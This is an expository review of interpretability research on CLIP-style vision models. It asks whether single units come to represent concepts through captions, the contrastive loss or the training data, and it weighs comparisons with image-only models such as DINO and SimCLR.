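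Concepts can line up with single units without training on captions. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that representational axes align across vision networks with different architectures and learning objectives. They also find that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage. This efficiency favors representing a common concept with one unit, whatever the training signal.

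The optimizer can also favor particular axes. Adam, a standard optimizer for transformers, scales each parameter's step using running averages of that parameter's own past gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) links this to extremely large activations in particular channels of language models. A modified optimizer that computes the averages in a rotated basis nearly eliminated these activations. In principle, Adam could make even CLIP's output coordinates somewhat different from other directions, despite the symmetry of the loss. But this finding is not evidence that the axes Adam favors represent concepts.

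These effects can be small where no nonlinearity acts directly. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single units between pairs of language models by how similarly they responded to 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original units did better in all 12 pairs, but still fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find. They call such axes "partially canonical". The study tested only language models, so its results may not hold for the coordinates that run between blocks in CLIP's transformers.

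### Wide layers, narrow layers and shared units

These symmetries suggest another reason why Ghiasi and colleagues got clearer synthesized images from the 3,072-wide feed-forward layers than from the 768-wide keys, queries and values. They attribute the difference to width, arguing that the network has to pack many concepts into each of the 768 coordinates but has room to separate them in the wider layer.

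But the wide layer also applies a nonlinearity, GELU, to each of its units, and Ghiasi and colleagues visualized the activations after that step. Attention uses keys and queries only through their dot products, so rotating both together within a head changes nothing, just as at CLIP's output. Values pass through a weighted average and then a matrix, which can also absorb a rotation. The coordinates of all three could therefore be unreadable even if there were many of them. Ghiasi and colleagues made the comparison mainly on a ViT-B/16 outside their CLIP experiments, and it doesn't separate the effect of width from that of the nonlinearity. Rotating the 3,072 activations before synthesizing images would keep the width but remove the axes set by the nonlinearity, which would show how much each contributes.

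Limited width is still a real constraint, because dot products of $d$-dimensional embeddings can't exactly reproduce a PMI table of rank above $d+1$. A case with two dimensions shows what happens to the coordinates. Suppose there are three mutually exclusive concepts, each equally different from the other two. Three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart give the right scores:

| Concept | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
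|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each image has a dot product of 1 with captions about its own concept and −0.5 with the others, and the constant in the optimal score makes up the remaining difference. The model makes no errors, but its coordinates don't match the concepts one to one. The first is high for dogs and equally low for cars and trees, and the second separates cars from trees but is zero for dogs. No rotation gives each concept its own coordinate, because there are three concepts and only two coordinates.

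A fourth concept, equally different from the other three, would need a third dimension. In two dimensions, four evenly spaced vectors make each concept more similar to its neighbors than to the one opposite, but in the table they are all equally similar, so the model can no longer get every score right. If the model had to represent 20,000 common English words separately, a 512-dimensional embedding would have about 39 words per coordinate, and a 3,072-wide layer would have about 6.5.

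Sharing a unit between concepts does less harm when few of them occur in the same image. A unit that responds to both giraffes and trumpets rarely has to handle both at once, and other units can indicate which is present. Researchers call this *superposition*, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The rank limit applies only to the final embedding, so extending this reasoning to hidden layers is an analogy. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit that responds to several things can still follow one of them more closely than a random mixture of units would.

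### Splitting heads and neurons into labeled parts

If concepts are spread over many units, one way to study a unit is to calculate what it adds to the final embedding and compare that with text. Vision Transformers make this convenient. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so, apart from a normalization step, the embedding is a sum:

$$\mathbf{z}=P\Big[\mathbf{e}+\sum_l \text{attention}_l(I)+\sum_l \text{feed-forward}_l(I)\Big],$$

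where $P$ is the final projection and $\mathbf{e}$ is the starting vector. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, replaced groups of these terms with their averages over many images. Replacing the direct contributions of all feed-forward layers lowered ImageNet accuracy by only one to three percentage points. Nearly all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers.

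They then labeled the attention heads in those layers with the TextSpan algorithm. It records a head's output for many images, then searches a large pool of descriptions for the one whose text direction accounts for the most variation in the output. It subtracts that direction from the output and searches again. One head's first descriptions were about semicircular arches, isosceles triangles and ovals. Other heads had descriptions of colors, textures or geographic places. A "counting" head had descriptions of pictures with six subjects and of pictures of the number 3, so it seems to combine quantities with written numerals.

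TextSpan always returns text, so a tidy list of labels is limited evidence by itself. Better evidence came from an experiment on bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Removing the heads associated with the misleading background cue raised accuracy on the hardest group from 48% to 73%, so the heads carry roughly what their labels describe.

A head is a natural place for a property such as color because the architecture keeps each head's coordinates separate. The coordinates within a head can be rotated without changing the result, but mixing coordinates across heads would change it, since each head has its own attention weights. Not every head has a clear role, though. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extends TextSpan to several CLIP models and scores how entangled their heads are. The scores were 0.34 to 0.36 for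 ViT-L/14 models and 0.44 to 0.54 for smaller ones, so heads appear to specialize more in larger models.

Neurons in the feed-forward layers have little direct effect, but later attention heads read what they write. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, follow that route. Neuron $n$ has activation $a_p$ at patch $p$ and always writes the same vector $\mathbf{u}_n$, scaled by that activation. A later head $h$ gives patch $p$ the attention weight $\alpha_{h,p}$ and applies a fixed matrix $M_h$. The neuron's contribution through all later heads is

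$$\sum_h\Big(\sum_p \alpha_{h,p}\,a_p\Big)\,P M_h\mathbf{u}_n.$$

Only the number in parentheses depends on the image. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, approximating each neuron's effect with a single direction left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, even though a neuron could in principle push the embedding in a different direction through each head. For one layer, the approximation accounted for only 48% of the variance. Each neuron's effect was significant for less than 2% of images, and the neurons that mattered most were in layers 8 to 10.

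Gandelsman and colleagues then wrote each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings. One neuron's top descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bulldog-like breed, and its top single words included "motorhome" and "yacht". Another combined snow and frost with "advent" and a holiday service. The second neuron's theme is clearly winter, but the first is hard to describe in one phrase.

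These sums used 128 texts each. In a 512-dimensional space, 128 well-chosen vectors can fit a good part of almost any direction, so the existence of such a sum shows little. The concepts in the sums also predicted which images activated the neuron, which is more convincing. A polysemantic neuron writes the same vector whatever activates it, so a picture of a limousine also pushes the embedding somewhat toward pinstripes, and other neurons have to compensate for the embedding to be accurate.

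In CLIP's ResNets, representing each neuron by a single direction works less well. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) found that doing so reduced ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, while treating each pair of neuron and attention head separately restored the full 70.7%. The restored accuracy follows almost directly from the architecture, since a single pair always contributes a number times a fixed vector. The drop for whole neurons is more informative, because it shows that a neuron's meaning can differ somewhat between heads.

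One neuron, for example, responds to butterflies in general, but its pairing with head 21 contributes most for butterflies on clothing. Keeping only the most important 20% of pairs and averaging out the rest reduced accuracy by about 5%. The pairs are still polysemantic, so splitting units more finely reduces the mixing but doesn't eliminate it.

### Making coordinates stand for concepts

Changing the training is a more direct way to test what puts concepts on single units. Forbidding negative coordinates is a small change, but it is enough to break the rotation symmetry of the output. Suppose dog images have the embedding $(1,0)$ and car images $(0,1)$. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(-0.71,0.71)$, and the second has a negative coordinate. The only rotations and reflections that keep both embeddings non-negative leave the two axes in place or swap them.

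Non-negativity also produces sparsity. In an ordinary dot product, positive and negative terms can cancel, so two unrelated embeddings can have a similarity of zero even if every coordinate is active in both. Without negative values, the terms can't cancel, and the similarity is zero only if no coordinate is active in both embeddings. Pushing unrelated examples apart therefore turns coordinates off.

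Wang and colleagues analyze a simplified contrastive loss for pairs of images. They assume that each matching pair consists of independent draws from one of $m$ hidden classes, and that the embedding has $m$ coordinates. One optimal embedding then gives each class $c$ its own coordinate:

$$\phi_c(I)=\frac{P(c\mid I)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}.$$

If every class also has at least one image that belongs to no other class, this optimum is unique apart from the order and scale of the coordinates. Like the pure dog and pure car above, these images have embeddings that lie exactly on the axes, which rules out rotating the solution.

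In experiments on images without captions, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for any given image. On ImageNet-100, a score for how much unique information each coordinate carries rose from 0.69 to 3.87, averaged over the 100 best coordinates. Averaged over all coordinates, it rose only from 0.47 to 0.48, so the improvement was concentrated in a minority of them. The hidden classes in this theory are whatever the matching pairs have in common. With captions, these would tend to be things people mention, but non-negativity itself has no connection to language.

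Researchers at Meta applied the idea to CLIP. *Sparse CLIP* adds a ReLU after the final projection of each encoder and widens the embedding from 768 to 55,296 dimensions. The researchers trained a ViT-L/14 this way, making about six passes through 2.2 billion image-text pairs. They made two versions with different limits on the temperature because small-scale tests had shown that a less extreme temperature leaves fewer features active.

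| | Dense baseline | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active at once | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Average accuracy on six general image tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| COCO: right caption ranked first | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| COCO: right image ranked first | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |

With only 0.66% of its features active for an image (about 365 of 55,296), the model still classifies about as well as the baseline. It does worse at matching COCO images with captions, which often mention several things. The researchers suspect that the sparse model mostly encodes the main subject. The wider projection also adds 14% to the vision encoder's parameters, and they do not establish whether the extra parameters or the sparsity accounts for the gains.

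Smaller runs on 15 million pairs show that the two changes depend on each other. Adding the ReLU alone lowered accuracy, while widening the embedding alone didn't improve accuracy and left every feature active. This fits the two obstacles to single-concept units, since the ReLU removes the freedom to rotate and the extra width relieves the crowding. Other ways of forcing sparsity, such as keeping only the 512 largest activations, worked worse, apparently because they restricted the model from the start of training instead of letting sparsity develop gradually.

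The researchers measured how readable the features are with a score called Clarity. For each feature, it averages the cosine similarity between every pair of images that activate the feature, then averages the results over all features. On ImageNet images, the sparser model scored 0.559, while two publicly available sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary CLIP models scored 0.519 and 0.521. The dataset baseline was 0.485. On web images, the sparser model scored 0.557, the autoencoders 0.509 and 0.450, and the baseline 0.422.

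The similarities come from OpenAI's original CLIP vision encoder, so Clarity is higher for features whose images CLIP already places close together. Labeling CLIP's units with CLIP is circular in a similar way, and Clarity would miss a feature that groups images by something CLIP ignores. The score also favors narrow concepts, since pictures of one footballer resemble each other more than pictures of joy do. A feature that only two images activate counts as much as one that thousands activate. The autoencoders also differ from Sparse CLIP in their training data and in the models they interpret, so the gap can't be attributed to sparse training alone.

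The features are easier to interpret through the text encoder. The researchers ran a vocabulary of 98,619 words through it and compared the words and images that most activate each feature. For most features, the words matched the images. A "dog" feature responds to photographs, logos and printed words, much like the conceptual units in ordinary CLIP. A "British" feature responds to images of currency, buildings and food, and in text it responds mostly to city names.

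Most features responded to both images and text, even after 1% of training, whereas sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary CLIP embeddings mostly find features that respond to only one of the two. The loss largely explains this difference. A coordinate that is zero for every caption adds nothing to any similarity score, but it takes up part of the image embedding's fixed length, which lowers the scores that other coordinates can produce. Training therefore favors non-negative coordinates that respond to both images and text or to neither.

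Individual features were much less stable than this overall pattern. The researchers compared checkpoints at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. Feature 40397 went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham". Another began with red fruits and assorted creatures, narrowed to rose hips, and ended as a detector for dog roses that still responded to the hips. A third changed from soccer players in general to Lionel Messi. Some of these changes look like the move from broad to fine distinctions expected from the gradient, but the change from one celebrity to another doesn't. The researchers don't know whether such changes reflect new knowledge or noise. Non-negativity doesn't prevent them, because swapping two coordinates in both encoders leaves the loss unchanged.

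The researchers write that their findings from the sparse models don't "directly transfer" to existing dense CLIP models. Dense CLIP has no ReLU at its output, so its final coordinates can still be rotated freely. The last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNets, where Goh and colleagues found the Spider-Man unit, does end in a ReLU, so its activations are non-negative, like those of the sparse models. But CLIP's loss never compares these activations directly with text, and nothing requires each of them to have a counterpart in the text encoder.

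## Language, loss or data: which one produces the concepts

CLIP's loss does not require any hidden unit to match a word, so the case that captions produce conceptual units has to rest on comparisons between trained models. Ghiasi and colleagues compared CLIP with classifiers that differ from it in captions, loss and training images all at once. Few comparisons keep two of these the same, which is necessary to isolate the effect of the third.

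### The same images, with and without captions

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Vision Transformers of the same size (ViT-B/16) on the same 10 million web images for 20 epochs. One, a CLIP model, used the images' captions. The other used DINO, a text-free method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops and recolorings of the same image. The researchers then froze both encoders and trained linear classifiers on their outputs. In a separate test, they connected each encoder to a language model and asked questions about images.

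| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Questions that require reading text in the image | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Captions evidently aren't needed to tell ImageNet's classes apart. They help a great deal with car models, probably because web captions often name the make and model. From behind, a Honda Civic looks more like another hatchback than like a Civic seen from the front, but captions for both views of the Civic can share its name. Captions slightly hurt performance on flowers, perhaps because people who post flower pictures seldom name the species. Liu and colleagues didn't count how often captions include these names, so both explanations are guesses.

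CLIP's advantage in reading text also depends on the language model attached. With Vicuna-7B, CLIP led only on reading, by 7.5 points, and the two encoders were within half a point of each other on general, reasoning and document questions. With Qwen2-7B, CLIP's lead on reading fell to 3.8 points, but it also led by 3.9 points on general questions.

Liu and colleagues also searched the training images for pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were close only in CLIP showed the same kind of object or the same printed words in different styles and settings, while pairs that were close only in DINO shared colors or a visual style. This resembles the difference between conceptual units and ordinary ones, although the search compared whole embeddings and the published pairs are a few chosen examples.

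Two small follow-up tests support the examples, the first more strongly than the second. In the first, each image contained one letter or digit. The average similarity between different characters was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated them better. The second test used simple patterns such as grids and dots, and the average similarity was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that DINO is more sensitive to low-level structure, but a gap of 0.02 is weak evidence, especially since different models spread their embeddings differently.

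DINO also uses a different loss from CLIP, with no negatives, so this experiment changes both the loss and the text. An earlier experiment, in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022), came closer to changing only the text. It compared CLIP with SimCLR, which also uses a contrastive loss but pairs each image with an altered copy of itself instead of a caption. Both used a ResNet-50 and the same images and image alterations. Small differences remained, such as SimCLR having twice as many negatives per batch.

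After CLIP trained on about 120,000 captioned photographs from COCO, linear classifiers on its features averaged 57.5% over 12 other image collections. The average was 56.0% for SimCLR, which trained on the same photographs but used altered copies of each image instead of captions. CLIP reached 61.3% when each training step drew one of five human-written captions at random. With the loss and images held fixed, replacing altered copies with careful captions therefore raised the average by between 1.5 and about 5 points, and SimCLR achieved most of CLIP's performance without any text.

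### The same images with different text

COCO's captions are unusually good because paid annotators followed instructions to describe the important parts of each picture. Santurkar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100,000 images from each of two web collections. Conceptual Captions contains filtered descriptions from web pages, and YFCC contains Flickr photographs with whatever titles their owners gave them. The researchers also replaced the original text with captions written by BLIP, an image-captioning model.

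| Average accuracy | Conceptual Captions | YFCC |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no text | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| CLIP, original text | 53.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, one BLIP caption per image | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| CLIP, five BLIP captions per image | 57.8% | 58.8% |

On YFCC, rewriting the captions with BLIP raised CLIP's accuracy by 20 points, with the same images and loss. Some of this gain comes from what BLIP had already learned from many more image-text pairs. But the table does show that text can also do harm. Flickr titles often add context that isn't visible in the picture, and a model trained to match such titles learns worse features than one that never sees them.

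Santurkar and colleagues found that two properties of captions mattered: how fully they describe what is visible, and how consistent they are. By the first measure, one COCO pair was worth about two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. To test consistency, they built artificial captions from COCO's object labels. When the captions listed every object and always used the same word for it, average accuracy was 59.2%, higher than with single human-written captions. When the captions used random synonyms and left out some objects, accuracy fell to 56.6%. This agrees with the gradient calculation, in which a word has a lasting effect only if it keeps appearing with the same visible feature.

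More data can make up for poor captions. With 500,000 YFCC images and their original titles, CLIP reached 58.8% and SimCLR 55.4%. SimCLR improved so little with more data that Santurkar and colleagues thought a caption could help more than any number of extra images. But their largest training set had 2 million images, and later work with billions of images has made that extrapolation doubtful.

All these numbers are classification accuracies. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, came closer to the question by counting concepts. They used Broden, a collection of 63,305 images labeled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, scenes, parts, textures and colors. For each model, the count took three steps:

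1. Take the matrix that turns the image features into scores for ImageNet's classes. In CLIP, its rows are the text embeddings of the class names. In a classifier, training sets them.
2. Split this matrix by singular value decomposition into perpendicular directions in the feature space.
3. Count a concept as encoded if the position of images along at least one direction separates those that show the concept from those that don't, with an average precision of at least 0.9.

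CLIP models trained on web data encoded substantially more concepts than classifiers of the same architecture trained on ImageNet. The different training images could explain this gap, but Crabbé and colleagues also examined three CLIP ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-Captions, a subset of ImageNet with its original web text. One was trained on titles, one on titles and descriptions, and one on titles, descriptions and tags. The first two also encoded relatively many concepts, whereas the third encoded barely more than the supervised ResNet-50. The average number of concepts per direction was 10.5 in the first two and 4.5 in the third.

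This is the best evidence that text affects the concepts themselves, because the three models differ only in their captions. Unexpectedly, the model with the most text had the fewest concepts. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that tags are less diverse. Tags may also often repeat the class name, because ImageNet's collectors found its pictures by searching for those names. Matching images to such text would then be almost the same task as classification. Xue and colleagues' linear analysis similarly suggests that captions lose their advantage once they contain only the class label.

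Better classification does not explain the extra concepts either. The three ImageNet-Captions models correctly classified only 25% to 28% of ImageNet images when choosing among class names, compared with 70% for the supervised ResNet-50. They also lacked CLIP's robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images. Robustness thus varied with the training images, as Fang and colleagues had found in 2022, while the number of concepts varied with the text.

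The counts support only tentative conclusions. Only one model was trained on each version of the text, so chance differences between training runs could affect the counts. The directions tested in CLIP come from its text encoder, which may favor concepts with names. If a concept has only a few images, one of several hundred directions may separate them from the other images by chance.

Most of the concepts were also shared. For the ViT-B/16 architecture, 516 concepts appeared in OpenAI's CLIP, in a version fine-tuned on ImageNet and in a supervised classifier, and 77 appeared only in the original CLIP. Learning to classify images was therefore enough to produce most of the object, scene and texture concepts in Broden. But Broden has no category like "Spider-Man", so the count is weak evidence about the concepts that made CLIP's units famous.

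### The same kind of text with a different loss

The most direct evidence about the contrastive loss is a side remark in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. CLIP's developers had given Goh and colleagues a version from earlier experiments that learned to generate captions word by word instead of matching them to images. Goh and colleagues write, "The features seem pretty similar." The remark is weak evidence because it comes without counts or examples, but it concerns the features themselves and suggests that conceptual units depend more on text than on a contrastive loss.

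There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose a model has to predict each word $w_t$ of a caption $T$ from the earlier words and an image embedding $Z$. Its average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about the caption that remains once the embedding is known:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log p(w_t\mid w_{<t},Z)\;\ge\;H(T)-\mathrm{MI}(Z;T).$$

The entropy of the captions, $H(T)$, is the same for every vision encoder. The minimum contrastive loss, about $\ln N-\mathrm{MI}(Z;T)$, depends on the encoder through the same mutual information, so the two losses reward the same content.

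The two losses can still differ in practice. For the earlier caption, "two giraffes to the left of an acacia at dusk", a contrastive model can match the image to its caption from "giraffe" alone if no other caption in the batch mentions one. A captioning model also has to predict "two", "acacia" and "dusk", whatever else is in the batch. However, its caption generator processes the image features through further layers, so it could use information that CLIP's dot product can't. Neither loss ties concepts to single output coordinates, because the first matrix of the caption generator can compensate for a rotation of the features, as CLIP's text encoder can.

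Later models such as CoCa train one vision encoder with a contrastive loss and a captioning loss at the same time. Crabbé and colleagues counted 674 concepts in CoCa's ViT-B/32 version and 747 in its ViT-L/14. After fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels, the counts fell to 530 and 629, although ImageNet accuracy rose from 64% to 76% for the ViT-B/32 and from 76% to 84% for the ViT-L/14. The same thing happened with CLIP. When class labels replace the captions, some concepts the model had learned disappear from the directions used for classification.

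Liu and colleagues changed the loss in a more controlled way. Using the same 10 million images, they trained one encoder with SigLIP's sigmoid loss and another with the ordinary contrastive loss, but with a frozen language model, Vicuna-7B, in place of the text encoder. The second version is relevant to the concern that CLIP's text encoder might do most of the adapting. A frozen language model can't change its features to suit the images, so the vision encoder has to adapt much more.

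Average accuracy over 20 question-answering tests was 41.4% for ordinary CLIP, 40.8% with the sigmoid loss and 40.5% with the frozen text encoder. Liu and colleagues conclude that the form of language supervision makes little difference. However, DINO, which was trained without any text, scored 40.7% on the same tests, between the two variants. Since the average barely differs between models trained with and without captions, it can't be used to decide how captions should enter the loss. Separate results on reading text or on car models would be more useful.

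### Concepts without captions

The rival explanation is that concepts come from the world and language only names them. Dogs look alike and tend to appear in similar places, so a model that organizes enough images well should group dogs together even if it never sees the word "dog".

The oldest evidence for this comes from single units. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues reported that object detectors emerge in networks trained to classify scenes, like the AlexNet in Bau and colleagues' later rotation test. The training labels were words for whole scenes, such as "bedroom", and did not identify which part of the picture was a lamp. DINOv3 was trained without even scene labels, yet some of its units passed Zaigrajew and colleagues' label test. Dravid and colleagues also found "Rosetta Neurons", units that respond to the same patterns in vision models with different architectures, tasks and training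 data.

Units that detect objects are a weaker phenomenon than conceptual units, since objects of one kind, such as lamps, look alike. A method like DINO might still link a face to a name, because it pulls together the representations of different crops of the same picture, and one crop of a film poster may show an actor while another shows the printed title. Images that contain text could thus teach a model some of what captions do, though this would presumably take a great many such images, and how much the model would learn is an empirical question.

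Image-only training has achieved very good accuracy at scale. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a public collection built to reproduce CLIP's data. One series used the DINOv2 method on the images alone, and the other used CLIP on the images and captions. Both ranged from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. To evaluate each vision encoder, they froze it, attached it to a Llama-3 8B language model and averaged the results of 16 question-answering benchmarks.

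CLIP's scores largely stopped improving after 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and had a higher average from 5 billion upward. CLIP remained better at reading text and charts, but the largest image-only model closed that gap after seeing 8 billion images, counting repeats. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, also improved steadily with size. These results contradict the idea that image-only training hits a low ceiling, which had seemed plausible given SimCLR's behavior on 2 million images.

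Data also mattered in this study. Image-only models trained on ImageNet did worse on every measure, and making them larger didn't help. Training on a higher share of pictures that contain writing especially improved the reading of text and charts. MetaCLIP selects its image-text pairs by their text, as OpenAI did, so captions influenced which pictures the image-only models were trained on, even though the models never saw the captions.

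The evaluation reintroduces language in a second way. The researchers trained a small nonlinear adapter between the vision encoder and the language model, then the language model itself, on questions and answers about images. A high score shows that the encoder's features contain the necessary information in a form this training can exploit, but not that they had a direction or a unit for each concept before the language model was attached.

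Other work compares image-only models with language models directly. In *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024) used the captioned photographs in COCO to test whether images that are close together in a vision encoder have captions that are close together in a separately trained language encoder. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two tables of pairwise similarities and equals 1 if they are the same up to a scale factor. DINOv2 and a RoBERTa-based sentence encoder scored 0.72. Shuffling the captions of 20% of the images lowered the score to 0.46, and shuffling all of them lowered it to 0.01.

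This correspondence is strong enough to match images with captions. Maniparambil and colleagues gave an algorithm 320 correct pairs, then had it assign 500 shuffled captions to 500 new images by searching for the arrangement with the highest CKA. It got 66.0% right with DINOv2 and 72.3% with CLIP's vision encoder, using the same separate sentence encoder for both. On a related retrieval task, DINOv2 scored slightly higher than CLIP, 70.5% to 69.9%. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and CLIP on 400 million.

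Maniparambil and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language supervision brings vision encoders closer to language when the training sets are of comparable size. Their example, CLIP against DINOv2, is open to doubt because CLIP had almost three times as many images. They also compared models trained only on ImageNet. Every encoder trained on class labels was closer to the language encoder than any self-supervised one, so even one word per picture seems to help.

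Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a theory of why such correspondence should arise. They propose that as neural networks grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whatever the form of the data. The mathematical version starts from a world of discrete events. Each event produces one image and one sentence, and no information is lost either way. An image-only contrastive model learns which images occur near each other in time. At its optimum, the similarity of two images $x_a$ and $x_b$ is

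$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)+\text{constant}.$$

This result is like the one for CLIP, except that the PMI relates two images instead of an image and a caption. Because each image corresponds to exactly one event, the PMI of two images equals the PMI of their events. The same argument applies to sentences. A vision model and a language model trained separately would therefore learn the same pattern of similarities, up to a constant, without seeing any image-caption pairs.

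Huh and colleagues derived one layout of colors from how often colors occur together in small photographs, and another from language models. Both roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive. If this holds beyond color, captions mainly reduce the amount of data a model needs, which would also explain why Fan and colleagues found that CLIP's lead among smaller models disappeared in larger ones.

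The assumption that no information is lost is false for ordinary captions, since "a dog" fits millions of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the amount of information shared by images and text limits how far models can converge. In the tests behind their hypothesis, longer and more detailed captions increased the agreement between vision and language models. Training on captions also had an effect, since CLIP's vision encoders agreed with language models more than image-only encoders did, and the agreement fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

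The agreement was also low in absolute terms. Huh and colleagues took each item's $k$ nearest neighbors among the images and among the captions and measured the share in common:

$$s_i=\frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

The average over all items was only 0.16 out of 1. They did not determine whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the difference is mostly real. The original test used only 1,024 image-caption pairs, so a vehicle's nearest neighbor might be the only other vehicle in the collection. When they compared each item's $k=10$ nearest neighbors in DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the average share in common was 0.135. It fell to 0.008 when they searched among 15 million items instead. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision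 models, stayed about as similar as before. Agreement across images and text also held up when $k$ grew in proportion to the collection, so the models share broad categories but differ within them.

Koepke and colleagues illustrate the difference with cars. Given a large collection, a vision model finds another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. This fits the controlled experiment of Liu and colleagues, in which CLIP beat DINO most clearly on car models. Images alone seem to be enough to produce the concept "car", but captions matter more when the distinction people name is less visible than others in the picture.

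Researchers still dispute how much vision and language models continue to converge as they improve. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent language models and that richer captions don't close the gap in fine detail. A year earlier, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) had described a more detailed correspondence between vision and language models, with shared structure that reflects subtle human judgments. In November 2026, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reported that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. It also found that separately trained vision and language models can agree more than the two halves of an explicitly aligned vision-language model, though much less than two models of the same kind.

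Some of this disagreement may come from the captions used for testing. A language model's embedding of a caption reflects both the scene and arbitrary details of the wording, and language models differ in how much the wording affects the embedding. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that correcting for this noise changes both the ranking of models and the apparent effect of scale.

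### Comparisons that reach features and units

None of these similarity measures can detect whether individual units represent single concepts. CKA in its usual linear form and the nearest-neighbor score both depend only on dot products between embeddings from the same model, so a rotation could remove every single-concept unit without changing either score. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is therefore a rival explanation for concept structure in the embedding space, but it does not explain why some of that structure lies on single units.

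In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on layer 11 activations from two ViT-B/16 encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. The CLIP autoencoder had 24,576 features, one of which responded to photographs of car accidents, crashed planes, cartoon crashes and damaged metal in general. In DINOv2, they found features for particular aspects of accidents, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but none that covered accidents in all these styles. The closest feature missed some of the examples, and the ImageNet images that activated it most had nothing to do with crashes.

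The result was similar for countries. A "Brazil" feature in CLIP responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the national flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The best candidate for a Brazil feature in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps, so Stevens and colleagues rejected it.

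These examples are the clearest sign that CLIP represents a different kind of concept. They fit what captions would teach, since "crash" and "Brazil" apply to pictures that look nothing alike. Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to language supervision and write that purely visual training "cannot achieve" such world knowledge. That claim is too strong, because the two encoders were trained on different images as well as with different losses. The researchers also inspected features by hand, and in these examples they started from a CLIP feature and looked for its counterpart in DINOv2. Starting from DINOv2 might have turned up features that CLIP lacks. A sparse autoencoder with a different size or training set might also have combined the crumpled metal and the cartoons into one feature, or split CLIP's accident feature into several.

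The table separates what each comparison changed from what it measured:

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Captions and loss | Accuracy and similarity |
| Santurkar and colleagues, CLIP and SimCLR | Captions or altered images | Accuracy |
| Fan and colleagues | Captions and loss | Accuracy |
| Crabbé and colleagues, ImageNet-Captions models | Wording of the text | Concepts on directions |
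| Maniparambil and colleagues, CLIP and DINOv2 | Captions, loss and images | Similarity |
| Stevens and colleagues | Captions, loss and images | Autoencoder features, chosen by hand |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, CLIP and classifiers | Captions, loss and images | Random units, judged by people |
| Goh and colleagues, captioning version | Loss, possibly more | Features, by informal inspection |

The best-controlled comparisons measure accuracy, while those that examine units or features change several variables at once. Work from 2026 does not clearly close this gap. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) compares autoencoder features from DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP-2 in a shared setup, but these pretrained models differ in architecture and training data. BLIP-2 also doesn't represent training on captions alone, because its vision encoder came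 from contrastive image-text training. *Sparse CLIP* compares two models that both learned from captions, so it tests the effect of sparsity.

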